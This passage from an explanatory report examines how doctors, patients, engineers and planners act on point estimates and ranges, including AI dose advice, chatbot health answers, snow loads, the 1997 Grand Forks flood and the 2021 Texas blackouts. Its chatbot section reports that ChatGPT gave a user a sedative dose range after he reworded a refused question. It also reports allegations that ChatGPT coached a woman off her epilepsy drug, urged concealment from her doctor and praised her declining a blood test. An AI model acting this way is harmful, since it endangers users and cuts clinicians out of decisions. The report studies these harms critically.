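The AI gave a single number for each drug, without a range. Nagendran and colleagues suggest that doctors might follow such advice more closely if it came with an estimate of certainty. Gaertig and Simmons found that this had a small effect on online participants, who followed bad advice more closely as well as good, and to the same degree. Doctors know far more about their subject and might use a range better. A doctor who plans to give 100 ml/h and sees a recommendation of 250 can't tell from that number whether 100 is also reasonable. A reliable range of 50 to 450 would suggest that it might be, while one of 220 to 280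 would be a reason to look at the patient again.

### Stopping unsafe advice

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) moved the task to a simulated hospital room with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Thirty-eight doctors each treated six patients, prescribing before and after seeing an AI's recommended doses. The researchers had invented the recommendations, making four safe and two unsafe, with extreme doses of one or both drugs. As in the earlier experiment, the recommendations were single doses rather than ranges.

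Doctors changed their prescription in 105 of the 228 cases (46%). The researchers also asked the doctors whether they would stop the AI's recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. Doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The figure in the paper's abstract, that 92% of doctors rejected unsafe advice, includes cases where the doctor only asked for a senior colleague's opinion. Doctors would have neither stopped nor sought a second opinion on about six of the 76 unsafe recommendations.

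These figures probably overstate how well doctors would catch errors in practice, because the unsafe doses were extreme. In the experiment, one recommendation in three was unsafe. If a real system gave unsafe advice one time in twenty and doctors reacted at the same rates, only about 13% of the recommendations they stopped would be unsafe. Doctors who kept finding that they had stopped safe recommendations might become less willing to intervene.

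Doctors may also have been influenced by recommendations they rejected. Festor and colleagues calculated the weight of advice with the formula given earlier and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe recommendations. The same weight does more harm when the advice is further off. For example, a weight of 0.2 on a vasopressor dose that is 0.40 mcg/kg/min too high adds 0.08 mcg/kg/min to the prescription. The evidence from actual doses is mixed. Vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 mcg/kg/min after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice, but fluid doses shifted less after unsafe advice (40 ml/h) than after safe advice (80 ml/h).

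Asking for help offered some protection. Doctors wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before seeing the AI's advice, and this rose to 57% after unsafe advice. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice also tended to ask for help. Doctors with less than five years' experience asked more often than their seniors (70% against 28%). In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse followed a script to argue against the doctor's decision. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave in and accepted an unsafe recommendation they had intended to stop.

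Eye-tracking glasses also gave usable data for half of the doctors. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) counted fixations, the times these 19 doctors' eyes settled on each part of the room. The AI's screen received an average of 962 fixations when its advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Almost all the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. The screen also showed four kinds of explanation, including one that described how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives. The explanations received an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small sample.

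The full study also found no sign that doctors went back to the patient's chart or monitor more often after unsafe advice. They seem to have recognized an extreme dose by comparing it with what they already had in mind. This works less well for a dose that is only moderately wrong. It might also work less well for a range, because a range can be too narrow and still contain ordinary doses.

### Learning that the advice is wrong

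Doctors may not discover from ordinary practice that a system is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with decisions about whether to give a drug, rather than how much to give. In the first of two experiments, 105 doctors recruited online saw 60 fictional patients. An AI had labeled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The labels were false, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Doctors decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

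The doctors treated 89% of the patients labeled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterward, they rated the drug's effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, giving average ratings of 70 for the patients labeled highly sensitive and 51 for the others. The correct answer was 50 for both groups. In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, and the doctors did not notice.

Because the doctors followed the labels, they left too few "highly sensitive" patients untreated to learn how such patients do without the drug. A typical doctor left only about three of the 30 untreated. A recommended dose range could cause a similar problem. If doctors always prescribe the 40 to 60 mg that a program recommends, they won't find out whether 30 mg would have been enough.

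Drugs whose level doctors can measure in the blood offer a way around this. Vancomycin, an antibiotic, can damage the kidneys if exposure is too high and fail to cure the infection if it is too low. For serious infections, doctors commonly aim for a 24-hour exposure of 400 to 600 mg·h/L, which is the drug's concentration in the blood added up over a day. Dosing software can predict the exposure that a given dose will produce. Suppose a program makes these predictions for one patient, with 80% prediction intervals and a lognormal distribution:

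| Dose every 12 hours | Best estimate | 80% range | Chance below 400 | Chance above 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mg | 440 | 326 to 594 | 34% | 9% |
| 1,250 mg | 550 | 407 to 743 | 9% | 36% |

Both best estimates are inside the target, and both doses have about a 56% chance of hitting it. A doctor who sees only the best estimates has little reason to prefer either dose. The ranges show that the doses tend to miss in opposite directions, so the choice depends on which miss would be worse for this patient. 1,000 mg is the better choice if the kidneys are already weak, but 1,250 mg may be better if the infection is the more immediate threat.

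The doctor can then measure the drug in the patient's blood and adjust the next dose. The measurement also tests the program, whether or not the doctor followed its advice, as long as the program gives a range for the blood level at the dose the doctor prescribed.

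## Patients acting on doses and normal ranges from chatbots

Intensive care doctors can often spot an extreme dose because they already have a reasonable one in mind. Patients who ask a chatbot how much of a drug to take, or whether a test result is normal, usually have no figure to compare with the answer. The evidence on what they do next comes mainly from chat logs, lawsuits and journalists' tests, which show how a number can mislead someone but not how often that happens.

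### A range that leaves out zero

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student in California, died on May 31, 2025, after taking alcohol, the sedative Xanax and kratom, a widely sold plant-based painkiller. His mother gave his chat logs to reporters, and SFGATE's *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026) describes his last conversation with ChatGPT. Shortly after midnight, Nelson wrote that he had taken kratom and asked whether a small amount of Xanax would relieve the nausea. ChatGPT replied that the combination was dangerous and that he should take Xanax only if he hadn't had other depressants, such as alcohol. The same reply gave a narrow range of doses, the highest twice the lowest, to take if his symptoms felt intense or he was anxious.

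Craig Smolin, a toxicologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told SFGATE that he would never recommend any dose of a drug like Xanax to someone using kratom. Both slow the central nervous system, and too much slowing can stop a person's breathing. If Smolin is right, no dose in the range was safe, so even a cautious reader who chose the lowest one would have been at risk.

Dose ranges usually leave out zero because they are meant only for patients who should take the drug at all. A drug label lists the people who should not take the drug in a separate section, and a doctor turns to the dosing section after deciding to prescribe. A chatbot can give someone a similar range before anyone has decided whether that person should take the drug.

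Widening the range doesn't solve this. Suppose that 70% of the people who ask about a drug should take none, and that 80% of the others need between 40 and 60 mg. The range of 40 to 60 mg is calibrated for the people who should take the drug and wrong for everyone else. If the doses those people need are normally distributed, a range from the 10th to the 90th percentile of all askers would run from 0 to about 53 mg. That range includes the right answer for most people, but its midpoint of about 27 mg suits almost nobody. A useful answer has to give both a range for people who should take the drug and the chance that the person asking should take none.

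The warning may not have helped much either. A precise dose straight after a warning suggests to readers that the calculation already accounts for the danger. This is an inference, since none of the experiments described earlier tested a warning followed by a dose, but it fits Gaertig and Simmons's finding that adding a range made even bad advice more persuasive.

The condition about alcohol had a similar weakness, because the reply left Nelson to apply it when he had probably been drinking. His blood alcohol level was 0.125%, well above the usual US driving limit of 0.08%, and SFGATE concludes that he did not follow ChatGPT's advice. Smolin criticized AI for not asking the follow-up questions that safe medical advice requires. A chatbot that gave no dose until the user had answered a question about alcohol would not have depended on the judgment of someone who might be drunk.

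In an earlier exchange, in February 2025, Nelson asked ChatGPT whether he could safely combine a "high dose" of Xanax with cannabis, and it told him he could not. When he changed "high dose" to "moderate amount", it gave him a maximum dose. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, acknowledged in a blog post that August that parts of a model's safety training may degrade in long conversations.

The ChatGPT logs can't establish whether Nelson kept to the suggested dose, and SFGATE notes that he may also have used a much stronger drug related to kratom. It is therefore uncertain how far the range contributed to his death.

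His parents sued OpenAI in May 2026, and some of the claims from their side go beyond what is in the logs. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026), the complaint alleges that ChatGPT "actively recommended" mixing Xanax and kratom. CBS News reports a claim that ChatGPT told Nelson the combination was safe, which conflicts with the warning in the log. Futurism's *Not a Doctor* reports a narrower claim, that ChatGPT called the mixture risky but never told him it could be deadly. In Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, the family's lawyers call the dose recommendation "unprompted"; Nelson had asked about "small amounts" of Xanax, but not how much to take.

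None of these allegations had been tested in court when the parents filed the suit. OpenAI responded that the conversations took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. It also told Bloomberg Law that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical or mental health care, and that the company has continued to strengthen the chatbot's responses in sensitive and acute situations.

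### One normal range for everyone

A normal range can mislead patients even when it comes without advice. The Guardian reported in January 2026 that when its reporters searched Google for the normal range for liver blood tests, the AI-written summaries above the results (AI Overviews) listed numbers without accounting for the patient's sex, age or ethnicity. The British Liver Trust, a charity, warned that people with serious liver disease can have normal results on these tests, so a summary that omits this could lead someone to skip further care.

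Google removed the summaries for some of these searches. It said that it does not comment on individual removals, and that its clinicians had found that much of the information the Guardian questioned was accurate and supported by high-quality websites. Even if that is true, the summaries may still be unsafe, because a range that is accurate for the group it came from can be wrong for the person reading it.

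In an invented example of how this happens, healthy men average 30 units on a liver test with a standard deviation of 8, and healthy women average 22 with a standard deviation of 6. Both groups' results follow normal distributions. Separate reference ranges covering the middle 95% of each group would have upper limits of about 46 for men and 34 for women. A single 95% range for equal numbers of men and women would have an upper limit of about 43.

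A woman with a result of 40 would be inside the shared range, although only about one healthy woman in 740 has a result that high. If women with an early liver disease average 42 units with a standard deviation of 8, the shared limit misses about 55% of them, while the women's limit misses about 15%. The shared range also flags about 5% of healthy men as high instead of the intended 2.5%. Checking the range against the whole population would not reveal these errors, because it still covers 95% of healthy people overall.

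False reassurance is probably more dangerous than a false alarm, because patients who think a result is normal may be less likely to ask a doctor about it than patients who think it is high. The Guardian's reporting establishes a risk by documenting misleading answers, but it did not document patients who were harmed by relying on them.

### A schedule for stopping a drug

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, took lamotrigine to prevent epileptic seizures. She died in February 2026. Her parents sued OpenAI that October, alleging that a plan from ChatGPT to stop the drug contributed to her death. According to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026), the complaint describes a plan to go from 400 mg a day to nothing over about 25 days, starting on January 16. Wan worried that the drug affected her speech, and she wanted to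 be more fluent in job interviews because Amazon was eliminating her role. KIRO 7's *Seattle woman’s family sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT coached her off medication* (2026) reports that, according to the lawsuit, no doctor had recommended the reduction.

The New York Times examined Wan's chat logs and found that she raised concerns about the reduction at least 158 times, according to WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026). ChatGPT occasionally told her to talk to her doctors and trust them, but mostly it did not. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes an earlier exchange from the same logs about an antidepressant. Wan asked whether she could cut the pills without telling her doctor, and ChatGPT replied, "yes, you can absolutely do that". It called this a "self-initiated dosage adjustment", a term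 that several medical professionals told the Times they had never heard.

The lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT later sped up the reduction and described Wan's seizures and other symptoms as part of recovery. It also alleges that ChatGPT advised her not to mention the reduction at a doctor's appointment on January 29. According to the lawsuit, she declined a blood test of her lamotrigine level at that appointment, and ChatGPT praised the decision.

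The US label for lamotrigine warns that stopping abruptly may increase seizures and calls for reducing the dose in stages over at least two weeks, EconoTimes notes. The alleged plan was about 25 days long, so its length alone would not have revealed the danger. But the label describes how to withdraw the drug, not whether a particular patient can manage without it. Wan had been having near-daily seizures since about 2021 even with medication, according to Harrison Dupré. For someone in that position, a schedule for stopping omits the important option of staying on the current dose until a doctor has considered the alternatives.

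A fixed schedule also doesn't show how uncertain the patient's response is. A doctor supervising such a reduction could treat new seizures as a reason to pause or reverse it. If ChatGPT explained the seizures as recovery, as the lawsuit alleges, almost nothing that happened to Wan could have been seen as evidence against the plan.

The declined blood test would have been an independent check. According to the complaint, Wan's lamotrigine level after death was 0.64 micrograms per milliliter, about a fifth of the lower end of the laboratory's range of 3 to 14. That range describes the levels laboratories expect in patients under treatment, unlike the reference ranges discussed above, because healthy people who don't take the drug have none in their blood. The low level is consistent with a large reduction in dose, but drug levels can change after death, and the measurement doesn't establish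 the cause.

The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Frequent seizures raise the risk of such a death, so Wan may have been at high risk before the reduction began. No court has ruled on whether the reduction contributed. The plan was a series of single doses, so the case doesn't show what happens when a patient misreads a range. It is evidence about a related problem, in which exact numbers make a decision that needed a doctor look like a matter of following steps.

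OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said Wan had used an older version of ChatGPT that was no longer available. The complaint attributes the plan to GPT-4o, which OpenAI says it retired from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, about a day after her death.

### How often chatbots get doses wrong

Nelson also used GPT-4o, so neither case indicates how often current models give a dangerous dose. In October 2026, Doximity, which sells AI tools to clinicians, released its own comparison. *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the company found many errors in general-use models and better results from its new dose verification tool. Doximity benefits commercially from both findings. The comparison may still be sound, but it needs confirmation from researchers who did not build any of the competing tools and who choose their own questions.

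OpenAI's own tests cover health conversations in general. SFGATE reports that the version Nelson used scored 32% on "realistic" conversations and 0% on "hard" ones, while a newer model in August 2025 scored below 70% on the realistic set. These scores measure how well the replies met a list of criteria, not the share of doses that were right. They are also more than a year old.

Even a low error rate can matter to someone who asks often. If 2% of a chatbot's answers about doses contained a serious mistake, and the mistakes were independent, a person who asked 50 such questions would have about a 64% chance of receiving at least one. The harm would depend on whether the person noticed the mistake, which a test of the chatbot alone can't measure.

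An experiment suggests that such tests can overstate how well chatbots work for the public. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked what the condition might be and what kind of care to seek. The language models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group that used whatever sources they liked. Participants often gave the models incomplete information and didn't always pick up correct suggestions in the replies.

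The task involved no doses or ranges, and the models are now old. But the first of these problems applies directly to doses. A range that is correct for the patient a user describes can be wrong for the actual patient if the user forgets to mention kidney disease or a second drug.

### Checks before acting on a number

A patient checking a test result first needs to know whom the normal range is for. The range printed on the laboratory's report is a better starting point than one from a chatbot, because laboratories use different methods and often set separate limits by sex or age. If a chatbot can't identify which group its range applies to, the patient can't conclude from that range that their result is normal for them. Someone with worrying symptoms should see a doctor even if every result is inside the range.

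It is better to ask a chatbot whether to take any of a drug before asking how much, because "How much can I take?" assumes that some amount is acceptable. A patient can list every drug, drink and medical condition and ask whether a person in that situation should take none. An answer of "none" is a good reason to stop, but an answer that some amount is fine still needs confirmation. For a prescribed drug, the patient can ask whether to leave the dose unchanged. In the test by Tahermazandarani and colleagues, some models confidently chose a wrong answer when the right one was missing from the list, so a chatbot may not mention an option that the question leaves out.

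Asking the same chatbot again is weak confirmation, because it can repeat the same mistake. A pharmacist can check for interactions with the patient's other drugs, and the prescriber knows why the patient is taking the drug and can order a blood test. If someone may have taken a dangerous combination, a poison control center is the place to call, or emergency services if the person is struggling to breathe or can't be woken. A suggestion to hide a dose change from the prescriber is a reason to distrust the advice, because the prescriber is often best placed to catch the error.

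## Setting a load or capacity in engineering

Unlike patients choosing a dose from a chatbot's range, engineers have a standard method for turning an uncertain load into a design. Building codes specify which point in the load's distribution to start from and how much to add. Engineers still need to know what the two numbers in a range represent, and the method is of little use where no code applies, as with an emergency levee or a power grid's reserves.

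### From a range to a design load

Engineers start with a characteristic value, a load that is rarely exceeded, and multiply it by a safety factor. For wind and snow, the Eurocodes (Europe's standards for structural design) use the 98th percentile of the yearly maximum (Köhler and Sørensen, 2024, *Codification and load combination factors*). American engineers traditionally used the same percentile for snow and called it the 50-year load because it has a 2% chance of being exceeded in any winter (slides from NCSEA, a council of US structural engineers' associations). The name is misleading because the load has a 64% chance of being exceeded at least once in 50 winters. The safety factor, usually 1.5 for such loads in Europe, has to cover loads above the characteristic value as well as errors in the load model. Engineers allow for weak materials separately.

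Suppose an AI gives a 90% range of 0.8 to 1.4 kilopascals (kPa) for the heaviest snow load on a roof in a year, and the distribution is normal. The calculation is:

midpoint = (0.8 + 1.4) / 2 = 1.1

standard deviation = 0.3 / 1.645 = 0.182

98th percentile = 1.1 + 2.054 × 0.182 = 1.47

design load = 1.47 × 1.5 = 2.2 kPa

An engineer who treats the midpoint as the characteristic value gets 1.1 × 1.5 = 1.65 kPa, a quarter too low. Using the upper end instead gives 2.1 kPa, only 5% too low, because the upper end of a 90% range is the 95th percentile. The upper end of a 50% range would be a much worse starting point.

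The effect of the midpoint error depends on the shape of the distribution. Yearly maximum loads often have a long upper tail, and engineers commonly model them with a Gumbel distribution. The table compares a normal distribution with a Gumbel distribution that has the same 90% range.

| Starting point | Design load (kPa) | Chance of exceeding it in 50 years, normal | Chance of exceeding it in 50 years, Gumbel |
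|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, 1.10 | 1.65 | 6% | 38% |
| Upper end, 1.40 | 2.10 | about 1 in a million | 2.2% |
| 98th percentile (normal), 1.47 | 2.21 | less than 1 in 10 million | 1.0% |

A roof may survive snow heavier than the design load, because the materials have their own margin. But the two distributions have identical 90% ranges and very different extremes, so an engineer can't tell how safe the roof is from the ends of the range alone. The Gumbel distribution also has a higher 98th percentile, 1.54 kPa, so an engineer who expected a long tail would design for 2.3 kPa.

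A safety factor can absorb part of the error when a range is too narrow. If the true standard deviation is twice what the AI's range implies, the real 98th percentile is 1.85 kPa. The design load of 2.2 kPa is still above that, but the safety factor has fallen from 1.5 to 1.2. The roof may stand for decades without anyone noticing that most of the margin is gone.

Past weather may also be a poor guide to the weather a building will face during its lifetime. The Joint Research Centre's *Towards new European snow load map* argues for a new map that accounts for climate projections. An AI trained on old snow records has the same limitation, and measuring its coverage on those records won't detect the problem.

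### Numbers that already contain a margin

The opposite mistake is to add a margin that the number already includes. If the 0.8 to 1.4 kPa in the example were a range for the 50-year load, not for each year's maximum, the best estimate of the characteristic value would be 1.1 kPa and the design load would be 1.65 kPa. An engineer who went up to the 98th percentile again would get a design load of 2.2 kPa, a third more than the usual method requires. Either design load could therefore be right for the same range, depending on what the AI was estimating.

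A recent change in American practice makes this mistake easy. Before its 2022 edition, ASCE 7, the US standard for building loads, mapped the 50-year snow load, which engineers multiplied by 1.6. Structure magazine's *What Has Changed and Why?* explains that the new maps show a load already high enough for design, which engineers multiply by 1.0. Someone who applies the old factor to a number from the new map designs for 60% too much snow. Applying the new factor to an old number is more dangerous, because the result is 38% below what the old method gave.

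The 2024 International Building Code uses the new maps (Showalter and Adams, 2025, *ASCE 7-22 Flat Roof Snow Load Versus Minimum Snow Load*). Places adopt new codes at different times, so both kinds of number will probably stay in use for years. Weyerhaeuser's *ASCE 7-22 Snow Loads in IBC 2024 Strength Based Design Requirements* warns users of the timber company's design software that the meaning of the input has changed. A language model trained on documents from both periods could pair a load from one edition with a factor from the other. An engineer who asks a chatbot for a snow load should also ask which edition and return period it is based on and which factor applies to it, then check all three against the code.

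The American change was made because a single factor applied to 50-year loads didn't make buildings equally safe across the country, a problem also relevant to AI-supplied ranges. For example, two invented towns might each have a 50-year load of 1.5 kPa and Gumbel-distributed yearly maximums. In the first, the heaviest load in a typical winter is about 1.0 kPa. In the second, it is about 0.4 kPa, but the yearly maximums vary twice as much. The old method multiplies the 50-year load by 1.6, which gives both towns a design load of 2.4 kPa. The chance of exceeding that load in any year is about 1 in 20,000 in the first town and 1 in 1,000 in the second.

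A place with mild winters can be at greater risk than a snowy one with the same 50-year load. Structure magazine's *Snow and Rain Loads in ASCE 7-22* reports that, for most of 65 US locations, the new method changed the design load for a flat roof to between 0.91 and 1.30 times its old value, with an average of 1.12. An engineer needs information about the tail of the distribution to make a similar correction, and an AI's 90% range doesn't supply it.

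### Experiments on production and driving

Where building codes don't apply, people often have to decide for themselves how far to move from the middle of a range. Factory managers face this problem when they set production before knowing demand. Goodwin, Onkal and Thomson (2010), in *Do forecasts expressed as prediction intervals improve production planning decisions?*, asked participants to choose production levels for a series of products. Each unit short cost twice as much as each unit over, or the reverse. Some participants saw only a point estimate of the next week's demand, while others saw a 50% or 95% prediction interval.

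The intervals didn't improve the decisions. They also made participants less likely to adjust properly for the unequal costs of shortage and surplus, though a range should make that adjustment easier. This may be partly because neither interval marks the best amount to produce. When a shortage costs twice as much as a surplus, the amount with the lowest expected cost is the 67th percentile of demand. If demand is normally distributed, that is about two-thirds of the way from the middle to the upper end of the 50% interval, but only about a fifth of the way to the upper end of the 95% interval, so the middle is too low and the upper end of either interval is too high.

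Goodwin, Onkal and Thomson proposed a simple rule for using intervals and found that applying it to 85% intervals would bring decisions close to the best possible. Their experiment suggests that people need a method as well as a range. Structural engineers already have a method, the characteristic value, so they may do better than the participants did, at least on routine designs.

Showing people a best case and a worst case can do harm. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, gave 68 business students in Turkey charts of past demand for six phones and tablets. The students forecast the next week's demand for each product and divided 750 units of production capacity among the products. One group saw only the charts. The other two also read short optimistic and pessimistic accounts of each product's prospects, worded mildly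 for one group and strongly for the other.

The researchers had generated the charts by adding random noise to a constant demand of 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125. Students who saw only the charts missed it by an average of 17 units. Those who also read the scenarios missed it by 23 or 24, and their production decisions were further from the best ones. Commercial forecasting software missed by 11. The students seem to have given more weight to whichever scenario matched the latest week, such as the optimistic one when demand had just risen.

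The scenarios didn't make the students more cautious, either. Each student estimated the chance that demand would fall within 5% of their forecast, and the researchers used this to calculate the standard deviation the student expected. It averaged about 5 or 6 units in every group, but the true figure was 12.5 for the steady products and 25 for the erratic ones. Only 6 of the 408 answers implied too much variation. With a standard deviation of 5, demand would have about a 79% chance of falling within 5% of 125. The true chance was 38% for the steady products and 20% for the erratic ones.

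The participants were students reading verbal scenarios, and no AI was involved. Still, an engineer or planner given a low case and a high case without probabilities could make the same mistake by dismissing the high case because recent years have been quiet.

In *Displayed Uncertainty Improves Driving Experience and Behavior*, Jung, Sirkin and colleagues (2015) studied people's anxiety about running out of charge in an electric car, and found that showing drivers the uncertainty improved both their experience and their behavior. A driver's problem resembles a capacity decision, since the battery must hold more energy than the trip needs. But the result may not carry over to a decision such as the height of a levee, because a driver sees the estimate change with every mile and can slow down or stop to charge, while whoever sets the levee's height has to commit long before the water arrives.

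### Two river crests read as a range

The flood at Grand Forks, North Dakota, in April 1997 shows what can happen when people mistake two forecasts for the ends of a range. The forecasts came from a conventional simulation of snowmelt and river flow, not from machine learning. On February 27, the National Weather Service predicted that the Red River would crest at 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell, and at 49.0 feet with normal rain and snow. The service gave no forecast for a wet spring, and the river reached 54.35 feet.

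According to the National Weather Service's *Service Delivery*, a chapter of the official review, many users took the two numbers as a minimum and a maximum, though neither was meant that way. The higher one was close to a median, so the river had about an even chance of reaching or passing it. The lower one was the level expected if no more rain or snow fell that spring, and forecasters had originally developed it to help with river transport.

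Local decision makers did not all make the same mistake. The policy researcher Roger Pielke's analysis, quoted in Oceanography in the 21st Century's *El Niño Policy Issues*, draws on interviews with them in May 1997. Some read the numbers as a range, others took 49 feet as a ceiling or an exact prediction, and others allowed for an error of between 1 and 6 feet. On April 8, the local newspaper reported that experts were forecasting "a maximum 49-foot crest".

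Past outlooks could have corrected this reading. The National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology* lists the two numbers and the actual crest at East Grand Forks, across the river, for 11 earlier years between 1980 and 1996. The crest was between the two numbers, or exactly at the higher one, in only five of those years (45%). It was above both numbers in four years, which is the more dangerous kind of miss, and below both in two.

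The same record gives a rough upper limit for 1997. The river had exceeded the higher number by at most 4.3 feet, in 1989. If 1997 was like the other years, the chance of exceeding it by more than that was one in 12, so a planner could have treated 49.0 + 4.3 = 53.3 feet as an upper limit with about 92% confidence. The city's levees could hold back 52 feet, which FEMA's *1997 Grand Forks Flood By The Numbers* (2022) breaks down as 49 feet plus 3 feet of freeboard, the extra height that engineers add as a safety margin. The margin was normal, but adding it to a median repeated the midpoint error from the snow example, and that mattered more than the size of the margin.

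Even 53.3 feet would have been a foot too low, because the 1997 flood was unlike earlier ones. River forecasters predict the flow of water and then convert it to a height using a curve fitted to past measurements. Data from ordinary floods can't show how large the conversion error will be in a record flood. On April 14, forecasters predicted a flow of 110,000 cubic feet per second, which was beyond the top of the curve. The software extended the curve automatically, with a visual cue but no explicit warning. The review attributes about 3.8 feet of the error to the conversion and related effects, including 2.0 feet from the river's very gentle slope and 0.8 feet from bridges.

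The forecasts rose only as the water did. The National Weather Service timeline includes these entries for East Grand Forks:

| Time of forecast | River level (feet) | Forecast crest (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| April 14, 4:30 p.m. | 43.7 | 50.0 |
| April 17, 12:15 p.m. | 49.6 | 50.0 to 50.5 |
| April 17, 9:25 p.m. | 50.9 | 51.5 to 52.0 |
| April 18, 9:05 a.m. | 52.0 | 53.0 |
| April 18, 7:50 p.m. | 52.6 | 54.0 |

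By April 17 the forecasters were giving actual ranges, each half a foot wide and without probabilities. The river passed the top of the first range listed here within about nine hours. The reviewers found that these small increases in the forecast encouraged the people building emergency levees to add "just one more foot" until it was too late to move their resources to places they could still save. Levees on both sides of the river gave way at levels between 51.6 and 53.0 feet.

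Repetition had already made 49 feet seem certain. The Weather Service published the figure in February, kept it in two March updates and cited it until April 13. After a blizzard on April 5 and 6 brought 1 to 3 inches of precipitation, the forecasters dropped the reference to normal precipitation, because more than that had already fallen. They kept the number, with some reason, since the river model had been producing crests well below 49 feet before the storm. Users took the unchanged figure as a sign of confidence. It was also only 0.2 feet above the 1979 record, set in a flood the city had survived, so many people felt ready.

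The National Weather Service's *Executive Summary* puts the damage around Grand Forks at $3.6 billion, with no deaths directly attributable to the flooding. A correct reading of the outlook would have given people seven weeks to build higher levees, but nobody can know whether that would have saved the city. The early warning did help the Army Corps of Engineers obtain $8 million for flood protection. But on April 16 the Corps was aiming for a levee height of 54 feet, still slightly below the crest.

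A better range might not have satisfied every user. Some told the reviewers that they would want a range in future forecasts but would use only its highest value. Others wanted a range only if it was narrow, such as two feet from end to end. A two-foot range centered on 49 feet would have stopped at 50, more than four feet below the crest. The reviewers recommended forecasts that give the chance of the river exceeding each of several levels, which is what a levee builder needs to know.

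### When the extreme case is too mild

Texas planners had a number that looked much more like a characteristic value, but electricity demand still exceeded it. Before each winter, grid operators forecast the highest demand they expect. A 50/50 forecast has an even chance of being too low, and a 90/10 forecast has a 10% chance. As at Grand Forks, the forecasting methods were conventional and relied mainly on past demand. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), by the US energy regulator FERC and the grid reliability standards body NERC, compares the forecasts with estimates of what demand would have been if operators had not cut or managed it.

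| Grid | 50/50 forecast (MW) | 90/10 forecast (MW) | Estimated peak demand (MW) | Excess over 90/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT (most of Texas) | 57,699 | 67,208 | 76,819 | 14.3% |
| SPP (central US) | 42,062 | 44,452 | 47,000 | 5.7% |
| MISO South (Louisiana and nearby areas) | 28,459 | 29,562 | 30,977 | 4.8% |

Demand should exceed a 90/10 forecast one winter in ten, so doing so once doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. The misses on the three grids weren't independent either, because the same storm hit them all. The size of the excess in Texas is stronger evidence against the forecast. If peak demand were normally distributed, ERCOT's two forecasts would imply a standard deviation of about 7,400 MW, and demand would reach 76,819 MW in about one winter in 200. Yet this was the fourth time in ten years that cold weather had endangered the power supply somewhere in the country.

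FERC and NERC explain that both forecasts drew on the same past winters, most of them mild. Many homes in the South have electric heating, which draws much more power in extreme cold, so demand climbs steeply at temperatures that rarely appear in the data. Texas was therefore like the town with mild but variable winters in the snow example. FERC and NERC recommend planning for scenarios beyond the 90/10 case and basing them on winters in which extreme cold occurred.

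The other two grids' 90/10 forecasts had a weaker basis. SPP simply added 5% to its 50/50 forecast. MISO took the uncertainty from 30 years of summer peaks, which vary little in the South because every summer is hot, and applied it to winter. Both forecasts carry the same label as one based on a statistical analysis of winter demand. A planner who receives a "90% case" from an AI should ask how it was calculated, and test a winter forecast against past winters only.

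Lost generation contributed more to the blackouts than high demand did. ERCOT expected to have 82,513 MW of supply. In its most extreme scenario, demand reached the 90/10 forecast and 13,953 MW of generation failed, leaving a reserve of 1,352 MW. During the worst two days, an average of about 34,000 MW was unavailable. Subtracting that from the expected supply leaves about 48,500 MW, which is less than the demand forecast for an ordinary winter, so even a perfect demand forecast would not have prevented the blackouts without more working power plants.

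Frozen equipment was the leading cause of the failures, followed by natural gas shortages. ERCOT ordered cuts of up to 20,000 MW, and more than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for up to four days. At least 210 people died, most of them from causes connected to the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

The planners had considered most of these dangers separately. One scenario included very low wind power, and another combined extreme demand with extreme equipment failures. No scenario combined all three. If one had, it would have shown the planners before the winter began that they could fall short by 3,927 MW. That is far smaller than the actual shortfall, but it would have warned them that the reserve could run out.

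Extremes that share a cause are much more likely to coincide. ERCOT's extreme scenario used a level of demand with a 10% chance of being exceeded and a level of failures with a 5% chance. Both would be exceeded in one winter in 200 if the two were independent, but in one in 20 if every winter with extreme failures also had extreme demand. Structural codes often allow engineers to reduce the second load when they combine wind with snow, because the two rarely peak together. Grid planners can't justify a similar reduction for a cold snap, because it raises demand and freezes power plants at the same time.

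Separate AI-supplied ranges for electricity demand and supply, even if each is perfectly calibrated, don't show whether supply tends to fall when demand rises. Suppose that demand averages 60,000 MW and available supply 75,000 MW, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5,000 MW. The chance of a shortfall is 1.7% if the two vary independently, but 5.7% if their correlation is −0.8. The planner should therefore ask the system for a range for the reserve itself, supply minus demand, and check that range against past cold spells.

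## Setting a price or valuation

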